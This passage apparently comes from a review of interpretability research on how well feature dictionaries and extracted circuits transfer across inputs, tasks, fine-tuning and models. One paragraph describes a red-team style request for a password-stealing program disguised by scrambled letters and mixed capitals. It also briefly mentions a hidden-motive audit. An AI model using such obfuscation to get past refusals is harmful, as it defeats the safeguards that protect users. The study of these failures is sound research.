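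On Gemma 2 2B, whose true factors are unknown, the method without a shared encoder averaged 95.8% on eight text-classification tasks, compared with 94.6% for a standard SAE and 95.6% for a probe on the raw activations. These tests used familiar kinds of text, so they can't show whether the result about new combinations holds for language models. If it does, a dictionary could misdescribe a prompt that combines familiar concepts in a new way.

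### Circuits that change with the inputs

Direct methods have their own problem with repeatability. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied circuits for a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target, ten other words, and then the first five words again, after which the model should produce the target. They extracted circuits by removing one connection at a time and leaving it out if the output barely changed. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture, and repeated each extraction three times with new words.

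In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385 (shared connections divided by all the connections in either circuit). If the circuits are the same size, about 56% of one circuit's connections also appear in the other. Circuits from different bands overlapped almost as much, at 0.366. So a researcher who repeated the study with new words of the same kind would find a noticeably different circuit.

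The differences hardly affected performance. Circuits did about as well on another sample from their own band as on the sample that produced them. Connections found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own. About nine in ten of these connections appeared in just one of the three repetitions. Connections shared by at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest.

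The researchers checked that their method could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The method found different circuits for the two rules, and neither rule's circuit worked for the other rule. This makes the negative result for word frequency informative, though that result doesn't rule out specialisation at particular token positions or inside a component.

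In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words transferred better to common words (92% accuracy) than circuits found on common words did to rarer ones (72%). The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. A circuit extracted from easy inputs may therefore leave out parts that harder inputs need.

Extracting a circuit several times and keeping the connections that recur gives a more stable result, but takes more compute. The whole set of extractions needed about 736 GPU-hours.

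### Other tasks and stages of training

Bayat Makou and colleagues review earlier work and report considerable overlap between tasks. Merullo and colleagues found that identifying indirect objects and answering a question about the colours of objects share about 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium. Tigges and colleagues followed the indirect-object circuit through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the algorithm stayed the same while the heads that carried it out changed. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that Gemma 2B uses consistent circuits for subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish.

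Overlap in heads is weak evidence, because a head has many connections and two tasks may use different ones. To measure how much this matters, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections common to all five conditions in Pythia-1.4B and added every other outgoing connection of the same components. Accuracy rose by 85 percentage points, so selecting by component rather than by connection made an incomplete circuit look nearly complete.

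Causal accounts sometimes fail to carry over. Franco and colleagues found that different sentence templates for the indirect-object task produce different families of circuits, and that the same name-mover head can respond to different signals in each. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso report that the published circuit for this task fails on some ordinary inputs. Applying the account of the Mary and John sentence to a new template therefore requires repeating at least some of the interventions.

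### Fine-tuned models and unusual text

There is little evidence on whether a dictionary still works after the model is fine-tuned, and the results are mixed. Wang and colleagues could still find the toxic persona using an SAE trained on the base model. But Smith and colleagues got better probes after training their SAE further on chat data, and in the hidden-motive audit, an SAE that was not trained on the invented documents did not help.

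A dictionary may therefore keep describing concepts the model already had while missing those that fine-tuning added. These results do not establish how much fine-tuning makes a dictionary unreliable. A researcher can compare reconstruction error on the same text before and after fine-tuning, but the astronomical SAEs suggest that this measure is not enough on its own. Repeating a known intervention, such as suppressing a labelled feature and checking for the usual effect, would test the part that the researcher wants to reuse.

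A dictionary can fail on unusual text even if the model hasn't changed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for a program that steals passwords, scrambling the letters of several words and mixing up the capitals. Haiku refused. In the attribution graph, features related to refusal were active where the answer begins, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the words that caused it. This failure is unsurprising because the CLT was trained on little such text, but disguised requests are among those a developer most needs to understand.

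Patching doesn't require a dictionary trained on similar text. A researcher could scramble a harmless request in the same way, swap activations between the two prompts and find where swapping them changes the output. The hard part would be aligning the two prompts' tokens, because scrambled text is split badly.

### Taking an explanation to another model

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, applied feature dictionaries to six models from two families. They studied software that gives a chatbot long-term memory by calling the model for three separate jobs: extracting facts from a conversation; deciding whether to add, update or delete a stored fact; and answering questions from the stored facts. For each job, they traced circuits of transcoder features, switched off the ten most important features and compared the effect with that of switching off random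 features from the same layers.

In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, only the features for managing stored facts had a detectable effect. The features for extracting facts and answering questions had a detectable effect starting at 4 billion parameters. The order was the same in Gemma 3, where only the managing features had a clear effect at 1 billion parameters and all three sets did at 4 billion.

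The method might have missed some computation in the small models, since it holds attention fixed. The limit of ten features also makes it hard to compare models of different sizes. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the effect for extracting facts rose from 0.22 with ten features to 0.36 with a hundred, so the larger model seems to spread fact extraction over more features.

Some features served more than one task within a single model. In the same Qwen3 model, extracting facts and answering questions both use one group of late features, and switching the group off lowered the probability of the right answer about 47 times as much as switching off a random feature in that layer. The group was also involved in a second memory system with different prompts. A researcher who labels these features once can use the labels in all of these cases.

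The labels did not carry over to Gemma. Mao and colleagues kept the prompts, the test procedure and the hypothesis about which circuits appear first, but used a different set of transcoders and selected the important features again for each model. Direct methods also rely on reusing prompts, procedures and hypotheses. Hanna and colleagues devised a prompt design to study how GPT-2 compares years, and two groups that trained their own dictionaries later used it. A dictionary also provides features and labels, but mainly for the model it was trained on.
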